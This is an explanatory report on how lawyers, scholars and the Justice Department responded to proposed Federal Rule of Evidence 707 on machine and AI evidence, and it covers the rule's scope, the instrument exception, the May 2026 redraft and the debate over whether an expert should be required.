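# Reactions to Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 from Lawyers, Scholars and Government

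## What Rule 707 proposed and who responded

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have set a test for machine output, including output from artificial intelligence (AI), offered in US federal court without an expert witness. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern what judges and juries in those courts may consider. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers under the Judicial Conference of the United States, drafted the new rule. Judge Jesse Furman of New York chairs the committee. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, and most commenters wanted the draft changed or dropped. In May 2026 the committee held the rule back for further study.

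### The gap in the existing rules

Expert witnesses may give opinions that other witnesses may not, and jurors often have no means of checking them. Rule 702 therefore makes the judge screen expert testimony first. The party offering it, called the proponent, has to show four things, which the rule letters (a) to (d):

- (a) specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
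- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the expert applied those principles and methods reliably to the facts of the case.

When the parties dispute these points, the judge may hold a Daubert hearing, named after a Supreme Court case of 1993.

When an expert relies on AI, this test also applies to the software. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware, a damages expert used two commercial tools to help value eight patents. He could not explain how the first calculated its scores. He understood the second but gave its inputs equal weight without connecting them to what a patent is worth. The judge excluded his testimony. The case appears in an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reprinted in the agenda book for its May meeting.

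Rule 702 does not clearly apply when machine-generated evidence comes in without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a facial recognition match introduced through someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. That person is a lay witness, meaning one who testifies without qualifying as an expert, and a lay witness who only repeats what the screen showed offers no expert opinion. The output can even come in with no witness, because Rule 902(13) lets a party authenticate computer records with a written certificate. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School likewise writes, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

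The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements, does not help much either. Its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, which is impossible with a program.

In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued over his arrest and jailing in St. Louis, which were based largely on a false facial recognition match. The software had searched a database made up mostly of people of color with traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in its use. A federal judge allowed his claim of inadequate training to go forward. The ruling concerned an arrest, so although it is evidence that such matches can be wrong, it doesn't show that juries are hearing them without an expert.

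The Advisory Committee also had civil cases in mind. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025), which recommended publishing the rule, listed software that analyses stock trades to establish causation, compares two works in a copyright dispute, or estimates whether someone misappropriated computer code. A party might offer any of these results through a lay witness or with a certificate.

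### What the published text required

*Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* sets out the rule in two sentences. The first covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered with no expert, where Rule 702 would have governed the same evidence coming from a person. A court could admit such evidence only if it met conditions (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The second exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments".

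Under the first sentence, a judge would have had to imagine a human witness testifying to the machine's conclusion. If that witness would need to be an expert, the output would have had to meet the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The proposal left out Rule 702's opening words on a witness's training and experience, which have no obvious counterpart in a machine. For a facial recognition match, the proponent would have had to show that the photograph and the data behind the search were adequate, that the matching method was reliable, and that it had worked reliably on that photograph.

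The Committee Note, the official explanation published with a rule, gave more detail. Such notes guide courts but are not part of a rule's text. This one directed judges to consider whether the training data represented the population involved in the case, and whether anyone had validated the process in similar circumstances. It also listed dangers: use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend, analytical errors, bias in the data or formulas, and results that nobody can interpret.

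The Note gave a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer as examples of instruments exempted by the rule's second sentence (the instrument exception). It also excluded output whose reliability a court could accept by judicial notice, the Rule 201 procedure for facts not subject to reasonable dispute. The rule's text did not define "machine-generated evidence" or "simple scientific instruments", and this omission drew much of the later criticism.

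Furman gave two reasons for writing a new rule instead of adding a paragraph to Rule 702. Rule 702 had changed as recently as 2023, and a subdivision on machines would be too specific for such a general rule and hard to draft.

### Two standards of proof

Rule 901 already requires a proponent to authenticate machine output, that is, to show that it is what the proponent says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent can do this with evidence that the process or system behind the output "produces an accurate result". The standard of proof is low, even though that wording seems to demand reliability. The judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the requirement is met.

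Rule 702 requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence, so the judge must find that the method is more likely than not reliable. If a judge thinks a program is probably unreliable but accepts that a reasonable juror could disagree, the program's output can satisfy Rule 901(b)(9) and still fail Rule 702.

The 2025 federal appeals court decision in *United States v. Gafford* shows how little evidence can satisfy the lower standard. A woman whose mail was going missing put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to her own home, and it led to the defendant's residence. She could not explain how an AirTag works, but she had tested one by mailing it to her brother, and it had arrived. The court held that this was enough under Rule 901(b)(9). Professor Daniel Capra of Fordham, who drafts rules and analyses comments as the Advisory Committee's Reporter, argued in the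 committee's agenda book that such a foundation is sufficient only under the low standard. An AirTag reports a location and is very different from a facial recognition system, so the case is more useful for understanding the standard than for understanding AI evidence.

The low standard sometimes keeps evidence out. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted, with a certificate describing in general terms where the files came from. The defence argued that AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets. The judge found the certificate insufficient and required a further showing of accuracy. Capra objected that the judge had treated a reliability problem as an authenticity problem because no rule addressed reliability directly.

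In November 2025, during the comment period, the Advisory Committee tentatively added a passage to the Note on how Rules 702 and 707 relate to Rule 901(b)(9). Furman (2025) explained in the December *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that evidence that satisfied Rule 702 or Rule 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) would not be enough for admission.

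### Acknowledged AI and deepfakes

Rule 707 dealt with evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a program's comparison of two faces or two pieces of code. The parties dispute whether to trust the result. With deepfakes, the dispute is over whether generative AI fabricated a video, recording or document that a party presents as genuine.

The Advisory Committee has a separate draft rule for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). The party opposing the evidence must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. If it does, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Currently, testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough to get it before the jury, even against a credible claim of fabrication.

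The Advisory Committee has not published this draft for comment. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, only 15 of the 931 trial judges who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge. In October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned about fabricated evidence, but that few cases had come to light. Some people who commented on Rule 707 were chiefly worried about deepfakes. One, a nurse, wrote that police had arrested her based on fabricated evidence, a harm that Rule 707 was not designed to prevent.

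### How a federal evidence rule is made

The Advisory Committee drafts a rule and asks the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference body that reviews its proposals, for permission to publish it. After public comment, the Advisory Committee can revise the draft, drop it or recommend final approval. If the Standing Committee approves the rule, it goes to the Judicial Conference, then the Supreme Court and then Congress, and takes effect unless Congress intervenes.

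An amendment to Rule 801, on witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements, illustrates the pace of rulemaking. The Advisory Committee recommended final approval in May 2025, after public comment. The proposal went to the Supreme Court in October 2025 and to Congress on 8 April 2026, with an effective date of 1 December 2026.

Rule 707 got as far as public comment. The Advisory Committee voted 8 to 1 on 2 May 2025 to seek publication. The Justice Department, which has a seat on the committee, cast the only vote against. The Standing Committee agreed to publication in June. Furman had told the Standing Committee that publication carried no presumption that the rule should be enacted, and that the Advisory Committee hoped to learn from the comments whether a rule was needed.

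When the Advisory Committee met on 5 November 2025, nearly three months into the comment period, it had received no comments on Rule 707. Thirteen witnesses then testified at public hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026. After the comment period closed, its members came to prefer a substantially revised version (the May 2026 redraft), which would need a second round of publication. Capra calculated that even a prompt second round would put the effective date at 1 December 2028. The Advisory Committee did not start one, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

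### The respondents and the count

Individual plaintiffs' lawyers filed many of the comments, and their national organisation, the American Association for Justice, also commented. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defence firms, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, wrote from the business side. The Justice Department responded, and so did the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, the Innocence Project, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Bar associations, the Federal Magistrate Judges Association, former judges, law students and scholars commented too. The scholars included Andrea Roth of Berkeley, who had the original idea for the rule. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, testified for the defenders.

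At the meeting on 7 May 2026, Furman reported that 59 written comments had arrived by the deadline. Three supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it subject to revisions and 27 opposed it. Capra's memorandum in the Advisory Committee's agenda book gives the same breakdown and mentions a 58th comment, 18 pages long, that "hardly commented on the rule", but neither he nor Furman accounted for the 59th.

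The agenda for the same meeting refers to more than 70 written comments. That figure may include comments on an unrelated amendment to Rule 609, on using past convictions against witnesses, which was open for comment over the same period. Rule 609 drew 15 comments, which, added to 59, makes 74. But the agenda gives the larger figure under Rule 707 alone, and several organisations commented on both rules, so adding the two totals may count some submissions twice. Capra's summary has 65 entries on Rule 707, including two from the same lawyer. Late filings could explain part of the difference, but the committee papers do not establish the cause.

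None of these figures measures opinion in the legal profession. The respondents were self-selected, and people who expect to lose money or cases under a rule have more reason to write than people who are indifferent. The count also weights a single lawyer the same as the Justice Department and omits Owens, who made a submission for the hearings but filed no public comment.

The count indicates how much interest the rule aroused and how few respondents liked it as written. By comparison, the Rule 801 amendment had drawn eight comments, most very positive, and all but one of the comments on Rule 609 were strongly in favour. But the 27 opponents of Rule 707 did not all want the same thing. Jonathan, Benjamin and Timothy Redgrave opposed the published text but agreed that courts needed a rule, and proposed a replacement that would bar AI output from serving as expert testimony altogether.

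## Which machines the rule would cover

The published rule applied to "machine-generated evidence" without defining the term. Furman reported in May 2026 that most commenters thought it too broad. Lawyers who usually oppose each other shared this complaint. The committee had started the project because of artificial intelligence, but the rule's text could be read to cover evidence from almost any electronic or mechanical device.

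### The overbreadth objection

The Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that a computer printout is machine-generated evidence under the Black's Law Dictionary definition of a machine, which is a device whose fixed and moving parts work together to perform some function. The foundation accepted that the committee probably didn't intend this, but doubted that every judge would read the word narrowly. It guessed that the committee had chosen a general term so that the rule wouldn't become outdated, as old court rules about fax machines had. The foundation preferred a more specific rule, even if it might become obsolete, and suggested that the rule refer to predictive, probabilistic, generative computer programs.

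Capra himself acknowledged in an October 2025 memorandum that "machine" covers "everything from fax machines to bulldozers". But he saw a good argument that courts would apply the rule only to machine data that "approximates or replicates human thinking".

The American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) quotes both remarks but expresses less confidence in the courts. It lists evidence that juries routinely receive without an expert, including surveillance video, phone location data, electronic timecards in overtime cases, and patients' health records. A nurse can testify that she checked a chart for allergies before giving a drug, but she can't vouch for the hospital's software. Even a text message is partly machine-generated, because the phone adds the time stamp. The association expects few judges to hold a Daubert hearing over a thermometer,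 but it says some might hold one over a more complex device, and judges in the same district might disagree. It predicts "satellite litigation", side disputes that take time and money without deciding the case.

### Who would bear the cost

The burden would fall first on the party offering the evidence, who would have to prove it reliable. Stephen Herman, a New Orleans lawyer who was a lead counsel for plaintiffs after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gave the example of a drilling vessel. The vessel uses satellite positioning to stay above its well, and its crew watch gauges that show the pressure in the hole. They rely on both systems without knowing the error rates. At present a lawyer can put the readings before a jury by questioning a crew member. Herman expected that under Rule 707 an opponent would wait until shortly before trial and then object that the vessel's exact position was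 a matter of technical knowledge.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Transcript of Proceedings* (2026) records Herman's concern about smaller cases, such as a $100,000 claim under the Jones Act, the law that lets injured seamen sue their employers. A party to such a case might have to hire an expert to vouch for a gauge, and then defend that expert's qualifications. The objection would hardly matter in a case as large as Deepwater Horizon, where every side has experts.

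Herman adds in written testimony that the jury might never hear from this expert, whose only job would be to get the reading admitted (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026, *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707*). Even if judges applied the rule as the committee intended, some litigants would raise the objection just to make the other side spend money. Because many states copy the federal rules, the expense could spread to custody and landlord-tenant disputes, where people often have no lawyer.

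James Cooney, a North Carolina lawyer on the committee, questioned the drilling example. He said a pressure reading may matter, whether or not it was accurate, because it shows what the crew knew and how they reacted. Herman replied that the true pressure, or the vessel's true position, can also be in dispute.

Defence lawyers made a similar complaint. Robert Friedman of King & Spalding could not recall anyone bringing a Rule 702 challenge to a company's accounting output, and did not want the new rule to encourage such challenges. Kaitlyn Stone of Barnes & Thornburg expected that a party relying on a chatbot's answer would need training data that the developer would refuse to hand over. The opponent might then demand the user's past conversations, possibly tens of thousands, to show that the program had learned to say what the user wanted to hear.

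Roth denied that the rule would add much expense, because Rule 702 already covers an expert's software and Rule 707 would require no more of a party who used software without an expert. A litigant without money could still use Google Earth data, or a medical website's list of common symptoms, where a judge could take judicial notice of it. This argument is good for a facial recognition match but weaker for Herman's seaman, whose cost comes from arguing over whether the rule applies at all.

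### Output that would need an expert

The main reply to the objection that the rule was too broad was that it would cover only output that would require an expert if it came from a person. Roth said this limit was why the rule would not "blow up". Owens told the committee to ask "what the system is doing, not what it's called". Cooney contrasted a pressure gauge, which supplies data, with modern DNA analysis, in which the software begins to determine what is background noise.

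Herman's example shows that this condition is ambiguous. The imagined witness could be reading out what the screen shows, which takes no expertise, or reaching the same result unaided, which may take a great deal. The committee must have meant the second, since anyone can read out a facial recognition match. But hardly anyone could state a ship's exact position unaided either. To keep the ship's instruments out of the rule, its supporters need a further distinction, which the published text did not contain, between measuring or recording a thing and drawing a conclusion from it.

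A mercury thermometer would fall outside the rule on any view, because it takes a measurement and people without training read it every day. The American Association for Justice doubted that it even counted as a machine, since it works by the expansion of a liquid.

A Google Maps distance involves far more computing, and calculating one from scratch might well take a specialist, but it would be exempt for another reason. Capra told the committee that courts already take judicial notice of such distances, and the published Note excluded output whose reliability a judge could judicially notice. The exemption is less certain for the location of a particular phone. Lauren Yu of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that skyscrapers can block satellite signals and that users can disguise where they are online. She said that a location accurate enough for advertisers may not be accurate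 enough for the police.

The electronic log in a commercial truck mixes human and machine entries. The driver logs in and enters events such as loading and refuelling, and the device records the date, time, location, engine hours and mileage every 60 minutes while the truck moves. Tad Thomas, a past president of the American Association for Justice, testified that drivers, safety directors and records custodians routinely introduce these logs. Under Roth's reading, the rule would not cover them, because stored information is not an analytical conclusion. If a program used the log to estimate whether the driver was too tired to brake in time, that would be the kind of estimate an expert gives.

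Whether the rule would cover Cellebrite software, which investigators use to examine phones, depends on the task. Owens told the committee in May that an extraction that simply mirrors the phone may need no expert. But if someone then feeds the data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, Owens said, the result is an opinion and should have to meet the requirements of Rule 702. Roth likewise distinguished extracting data from working out who is a "key contact".

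The treatment of tools that copy data is not completely settled. In *United States v. Daniels*, a 2023 case in southern California, prosecutors tried to introduce Cellebrite results through a lay witness. An FBI examiner swore that basic extraction and processing takes "about 5 minutes of instruction" and that the software does all the work, but the court refused to allow the lay testimony. Roth cited the case as evidence that parties will try to do without an expert. The case also suggests that some judges will want an expert for work that the FBI regards as routine.

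People who broadly accepted the test disagreed about other devices. When Cooney raised the breathalyzer, which police officers use without understanding the science, Owens called it "the criminal equivalent of a thermometer". She would apply the rule, though, if someone asked ChatGPT to estimate a driver's blood alcohol at the time of driving from a later reading. Roth's written testimony lists blood-alcohol levels among computer-generated conclusions, along with DNA software results. Owens also thought a licence plate reader's output should undergo a reliability inquiry, while Jonathan Redgrave mentioned plate readers in arguing that some familiar evidence should continue to be admitted. The test therefore narrows the rule a good deal, but litigants could still spend money arguing about what it covers, as Herman expected.

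### The instrument exception

The committee tried to spare courts the easiest cases by exempting "simple scientific instruments", but hardly anyone defended the phrase. The Washington Legal Foundation objected to each word. It pointed out that psychologists call a survey an instrument, and that economists describe their field as a science, so the exception might let in the output of basic economic models. It also argued that "simple" is relative, since a pocket calculator is simple compared with a supercomputer but not with an abacus, and today's AI may look simple in a few years.

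Roth showed that the phrase "simple scientific instrument" could be read too narrowly or too broadly. A party could argue that a digital thermometer was not simple, because it is a small computer whose workings most people don't understand, while the owner of DNA software could argue that it was simple because it uses well-known statistical techniques. The phrase also didn't protect the evidence that worried plaintiffs' lawyers, because nobody would describe a hospital's records system as a simple scientific instrument.

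The exception for thermometers also weakened the main reply, that the rule covered only expert-like output. Such a rule would not need to exempt thermometers, so by exempting them, the committee implied that the rule would otherwise apply to them.

Friedman's written testimony of January 2026 puts "Basic scientific instruments" in quotation marks when describing the exemption, but the published rule says "simple". Neither word sets a limit on how much hidden computation an exempt instrument may perform. Roth had earlier proposed exempting technology that the public generally knows to be reliable. The committee rejected this in November 2025 because, according to the American Association for Justice, it did not want the general public to determine the rule's coverage.

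The association proposed exempting instruments "routinely used" to produce the output in question. But it had also testified that ride-share apps sometimes place a waiting customer inside a building or down the street. Furman asked Thomas why location data with a known accuracy problem should escape scrutiny because people use it routinely. Thomas answered that a court should examine the data only when someone challenges it.

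By then Capra had begun to think the exception was "kind of superfluous", because evidence that an expert would normally provide would not come from a simple instrument. Owens, Roth, Redgrave and Yu agreed that the committee could drop it.

### The May 2026 redraft

Dropping the exception did not solve the problem with the term "machine-generated". In November 2025, the committee had discussed two alternatives, "computer-generated" evidence and the output of "machine learning". In machine learning, a program improves from data without explicit programming for each task. The American Association for Justice preferred "machine learning" because word processors, calculators and digital cameras are all computers.

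John Rosenthal, a commercial litigator who also practises in AI, wanted the rule to cover only generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. He applied this idea to a claim that a product causes cancer. In his view, if a program summarises one medical study, the rule should probably not apply. If it summarises ten and concludes that they support a link to cancer, the answer is much less clear. If it combines the data from all ten and looks for a correlation between the product and the disease, the rule should clearly apply.

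Capra and Roth thought this too narrow. Roth's example was TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program with 170,000 lines of code that uses neither machine learning nor generative AI. She suggested "computer-generated conclusion" instead. She advised against "opinion", because a party might argue that only a human can have one. Owens warned against relying on technical labels, and specifically against "artificial intelligence", because many systems that do an expert's work don't fit the category neatly.

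The redraft used "artificial intelligence" anyway, taking its definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the draft Note, courts should also consider the Act's description of systems that take in human and machine inputs, build models from them automatically and use those models to form options. The redraft deleted the instrument exception and moved judicial notice from the Note into the rule. It kept the requirement that Rule 702 would apply if a witness gave the evidence, so output now had to come from AI and resemble expert testimony.

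The statutory definition does not require a system to learn, so Owens's warning may matter less than it seems. TrueAllele could qualify if a court treats its estimate of the strength of a DNA match as a prediction. The draft Note supports covering TrueAllele by describing AI as making predictions or drawing inferences from existing data. But the definition doesn't mention inferences, and a lawyer trying to keep such a program outside the rule would point that out.

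The four earlier examples mostly become easier:

| Evidence | Under the redraft |
|---|---|
| Mercury thermometer | Outside. It makes no prediction, recommendation or decision. |
| Google Maps distance | Probably outside. Software that recommends routes may be AI, but a court can take judicial notice of the distance. |
| Vehicle's electronic log | Outside if it only records. A program's conclusion about the driver's fatigue could be inside. |
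| Phone examined with Cellebrite | A copy of the data is outside. An AI tool's selection of key contacts is probably inside. |

Furman told the committee that the new term would make clear that faxes, emails and "cellphone extractions" were not covered. That removes the uncertainty *Daniels* left about whether Rule 707 would cover a plain copy, though a judge could still require an expert under the existing rules.

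The judicial notice clause also has a drafting problem, because the rule's text and the draft Note exempt different things. The text excludes "facts that may be judicially noticed", while the Note exempts an AI process if its reliability is open to judicial notice. If a court takes judicial notice that two towns are 40 miles apart, nobody needs to prove the distance, so excluding that fact from Rule 707 achieves little. If it takes judicial notice that a mapping program is reliable, the program's other measurements are exempt too. The Note's version would save litigants much more trouble, but the text would control.

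### The Justice Department's objections

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, said on 7 May that the redraft had not removed the department's concerns about coverage. Many technologies that courts commonly see combine AI with other techniques. The redraft's definition also differed from the one the department uses. Shapiro appreciated the judicial notice clause but called judicial notice "very subjective" and an unreliable way to exempt accepted technology. When Capra asked whether the department would prefer to drop the exemption, she said it would rather have no rule.

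In reply to the point about judicial notice, Roth said she expected courts to settle on which technologies qualified after a period of transition, which implies that they would differ at first. She considered the alternative, allowing analytical AI output in without any Rule 702 scrutiny, untenable.

Legislators or rulemakers could shorten the transition by naming technologies in advance. Florida law presumes that courts should take judicial notice of information from web mapping services in civil cases, but lets a party object and rebut the presumption. At the January hearing, Capra suggested adding similar detail to Rule 201. Roth said the Note to Rule 707 could meanwhile give examples, but the redrafted Note gives none.

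The department's point about mixed technology is harder to answer. The redraft covers evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence" but does not say how much of the work the AI must have done. An examiner might copy a phone's messages by conventional means, use AI to sort them and present everything in one report. Owens and Roth would separate the copied messages from the conclusions about them, which is workable if the report keeps the two apart. But if the AI chose which messages to show, even a page of accurate copies is partly the AI's work.

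The lawyers commenting on the rule knew they needed more technical advice. In January, John Siffert, a New York lawyer on the committee, had suggested that the rule might cover only "prompted" output. David Nagdeman of the National Association of Consumer Advocates answered that writing any program is in a sense prompting a machine, so the difference was one of degree. He was also hesitant about the term "artificial intelligence" and urged the committee to consult a technical expert. In May the committee's members asked for technologists' views on the definition and planned to hear them at a conference during the autumn 2026 meeting.

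## What test AI evidence should meet and whether an expert is required

The published draft of Rule 707 used the test from Rule 702, so a program's output would have had to meet the same four requirements as an expert's opinion. Some critics wanted a test written for machines, and others saw no need for a special test. Commenters also disagreed over whether a party should be able to meet the test without calling an expert.

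### The case for borrowing Rule 702

Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, have written about AI evidence for several years and found the draft helpful. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules summarised their comments in its May 2026 agenda book. They argued that AI evidence raises technical questions beyond most judges and jurors, and that Rule 702 makes the judge ask whether the method is valid and reliable. The *Daubert* factors, such as testing, error rates and peer review, suit software well. Grimm and Grossman also thought the draft would stop parties from calling the wrong witness to vouch for technical evidence, which they considered a common mistake. They did not expect a *Daubert* hearing in every case, because judges could order early disclosure of AI evidence and set a time for challenges.

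Capra mainly argued that the same output should not face two tests. Suppose an economist uses a program to estimate damages. Rule 702 already governs the economist's reliance on the program. If Rule 707 had its own test, a judge might have to exclude the estimate when the economist presented it and admit it when a paralegal did. An economist who relied only partly on the program might have to satisfy both rules. The committee could avoid this by taking AI out of Rule 702, but that would mean amending a rule that had changed in 2023.

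Lawyers for Civil Justice, the corporate and defence group, wanted separate requirements for "machine opinions", although Rule 702 would still govern any program behind a testifying expert's opinion. Capra wanted to avoid this split, but the Center for Democracy and Technology and five other groups gave a reason for accepting it. They thought Rule 702 was concerned with a witness's knowledge and experience, whereas software is more reliable if its makers trained it on good, unbiased data. Capra answered that a judge who can reject an expert for relying on biased data can reject a program for the same reason.

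The Innocence Project supplied five questions for a separate test:

- whether the system's data represented the population in the case;
- whether its makers had trained and validated it properly, with independent testing;
- whether someone had used it for a task it performs accurately;
- whether anything went wrong in the particular run;
- whether its record supported the conclusion drawn.

Capra matched each of the five questions to part of Rule 702 or *Daubert*. He showed that judges could ask them all under the existing test, but not that they would think to, and the Innocence Project had complained that the draft gave courts too little guidance. The May 2026 redraft partly addresses that complaint by writing Rule 702's requirements into Rule 707 and listing more factors in the Note.

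In *Public Comment on Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, Jon Polenberg (2026), a past chair of the Florida Bar's Business Law Section writing on his own behalf, rejected the comparison with experts altogether. He argued that AI output is information from a machine, not testimony or human opinion, and that courts already handle such information by asking whether it is authentic, relevant and likely to mislead. He compared it to the polygraph. Courts distrust polygraph results and often exclude them, but they have never treated the machine as an expert. He also pointed out that courts admit eyewitness identifications despite decades of research on faulty memory, and rely on cross-examination to expose the errors.

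Polenberg is right that a program is not a witness, but the reason he gives for Rule 702 applies to programs too. He says judges screen expert opinions because jurors cannot readily evaluate the specialised knowledge behind them, and jurors are no better placed to evaluate a facial recognition score. The eyewitness comparison also has a weakness, since a lawyer can ask an eyewitness about the lighting and the distance, but an officer who only ran a program cannot explain how it compared two faces.

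### The fear that parties would drop their experts

Three groups with different clients thought the draft would encourage parties to replace experts with software. They wanted different things done about it.

The National Association of Consumer Advocates considered Rule 702 sufficient "at the present time". Its representative, David Nagdeman, explained that under that rule, after the judge finds the analysis reliable, the expert must still defend it in front of the jury. Nagdeman (2026), in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, feared that jurors would lose this second check. He also doubted that judges could assess reliability, since developers guard their training data as a trade secret and often cannot explain their systems' output. The association preferred to rely on Rule 702 but would accept a narrow rule for machine learning. However, Rule 702 does not clearly apply when no expert testifies.

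The Washington Legal Foundation opposed adoption and thought the standard of proof too low. It imagined someone with no training in economics asking a program whether a merger would harm consumers, then testifying for the plaintiff at a much lower fee than an economist's. The foundation thought Rule 702's "more likely than not" standard suited witnesses the other side can cross-examine. If a rule was necessary, it wanted the proponent to prove the program's reliability by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, and preferably through an expert. This would create the two standards that Capra opposed, but there is a reason for the difference, because the party facing the software has lost the chance to question an expert before the jury.

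The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), in a letter of 16 February 2026, asked the committee to pause. If the committee went ahead, NACDL wanted it to adapt Rule 702's factors to computer output and apply them whether an expert or a lay witness presented the evidence. NACDL expected prosecutors to save money by dropping experts, leaving public defenders to pay for experts of their own. It also thought that no lay witness could satisfy the draft, so both predictions could come true only if some judges applied the test loosely.

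The drafters had tried to answer this objection in the Committee Note. They wrote that they did not intend to encourage parties to choose machines over live experts, and that proponents would find the standards difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet without an expert. Capra compared the rule to a "Go Back" road sign and hoped parties would read it and hire an expert. Roth added that lawyers can already offer this evidence without an expert, so an extra requirement could hardly make it easier to admit. That is a good answer on admissibility. But Lawyers for Civil Justice replied that a Note cannot control a rule's text, and the text described evidence offered without an expert and did not require one.

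The drafters also admitted that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern", even though an opponent could attack the output with reports, data and an expert of its own. The Note therefore suggested that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong, and that they should not assume it to be reliable, or unreliable, merely because a machine produced it. The May 2026 redraft omits "or unreliable", leaving only the warning against too much trust. That warning is worth giving, but it cannot show jurors where a particular program went wrong, as good cross-examination might.

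### The three redrafts

Capra prepared three versions for the May meeting, printed in the Advisory Committee's agenda book. They differ mainly on when a party would need an expert.

| Redraft | To get the evidence admitted | At trial |
|---|---|---|
| First | An expert must establish reliability. | No expert required. |
| Second | An expert is ordinarily required, but other proof can be enough in exceptional circumstances. | No expert required. |
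| Third | An expert on the AI process must establish reliability. | An expert on that process must be available for cross-examination. |

Most commenters who addressed the question wanted at least the first, including the New York City Bar Association, the Innocence Project and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU argued that the only alternatives were a lay witness, who does not know how the tool works, and documents, which nobody can question and which often come from the company selling the tool. James Beck, a lawyer, said the new *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for federal judges, raised so many questions about AI that only an expert could answer them. Capra pointed out that the manual allows for verification "through technical means", but accepted that it could fairly be read to make validation without an expert very unlikely for now.

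The third redraft would give opponents the cross-examination they wanted, but Capra noted that it would indirectly turn Rule 707 into Rule 702. It also has a drafting problem, because the clause governing trial covers any evidence that is "the product of artificial intelligence", even when an expert in another field presents it. A radiologist who relied on an AI-assisted scan might know little about the software, and would then need a second expert to testify alongside her. The Justice Department had already warned that the published draft might lead to demands for two experts, since doctors routinely interpret the output of monitors whose workings they cannot explain.

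Committee members preferred the second redraft. The draft minutes attached to Furman's May report record no vote among the three redrafts and do not give individual members' reasons. The second redraft, which Capra had presented as a middle ground, would normally require an expert but leave room for other proof, such as unbiased studies, that might become more common as the technology develops. One commenter, Jeffrey Fazio, said such proof was already possible with Sigra, a platform he was developing to verify its own output. Capra was sceptical because Fazio had a product to promote, but thought a strict expert requirement would become outdated if such systems ever worked.

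Even the ordinary requirement may be less demanding than it looks. The second redraft says the proponent must "provide" an expert, which Roth took to mean that the expert would not always have to testify. In current Daubert hearings, parties sometimes submit an expert's conclusions in an affidavit. Doing so here would save money, but it would leave no witness to question, as would relying on the vendor's documents.

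### What the proponent would have to prove

Furman's report gives the example of a machine-learning program that compares two works of art. Suppose a painter sues a poster company for copying her harbour scene. Her assistant uploads both images, the program gives them a similarity score of 92 out of 100, and she offers the score as evidence.

She would first have to show that the score helps the jury. Two artists who paint the same harbour will produce similar pictures without copying each other, so a score that measures general resemblance may be weak evidence of copying. The training data also matter, because a program trained mostly on portraits may not have learned which similarities are ordinary in harbour scenes.

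A validation study would have to test the program on pairs of pictures like these, some known to be copies and others known to be independent. Suppose the program flags 90 per cent of the copies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the independent pairs. If only 100 of 1,000 disputed pairs are copies, it will flag 90 copies and 90 independent pairs, so half the pairs it flags will not be copies. The court would therefore need to know the rate of each kind of error and roughly how common copying is among the pairs people submit.

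Even a program supported by a good study could have worked improperly in a particular case. Dorothy Haraminac, a forensic practitioner, wanted parties to disclose the inputs, configuration and error rates. Joseph Zaki proposed tamper-evident records that would reveal missing or altered inputs and identify the model version. Robert Thies also wanted the proponent to identify who ran the system, what settings they used and whether anyone could reproduce the output. These details could be decisive for the painter, because her assistant might have cropped the images or tried several settings and kept the highest score.

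Generative AI output is harder to reproduce. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust case, an expert had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember his prompt. The judge ran a single prompt through Copilot several times and got a different value each time. Haraminac suggested that courts look for stability instead of exact reproducibility. In the painter's case, scores of 91, 92 and 93 on repeated runs would be reassuring, but scores of 40 and 92 would not.

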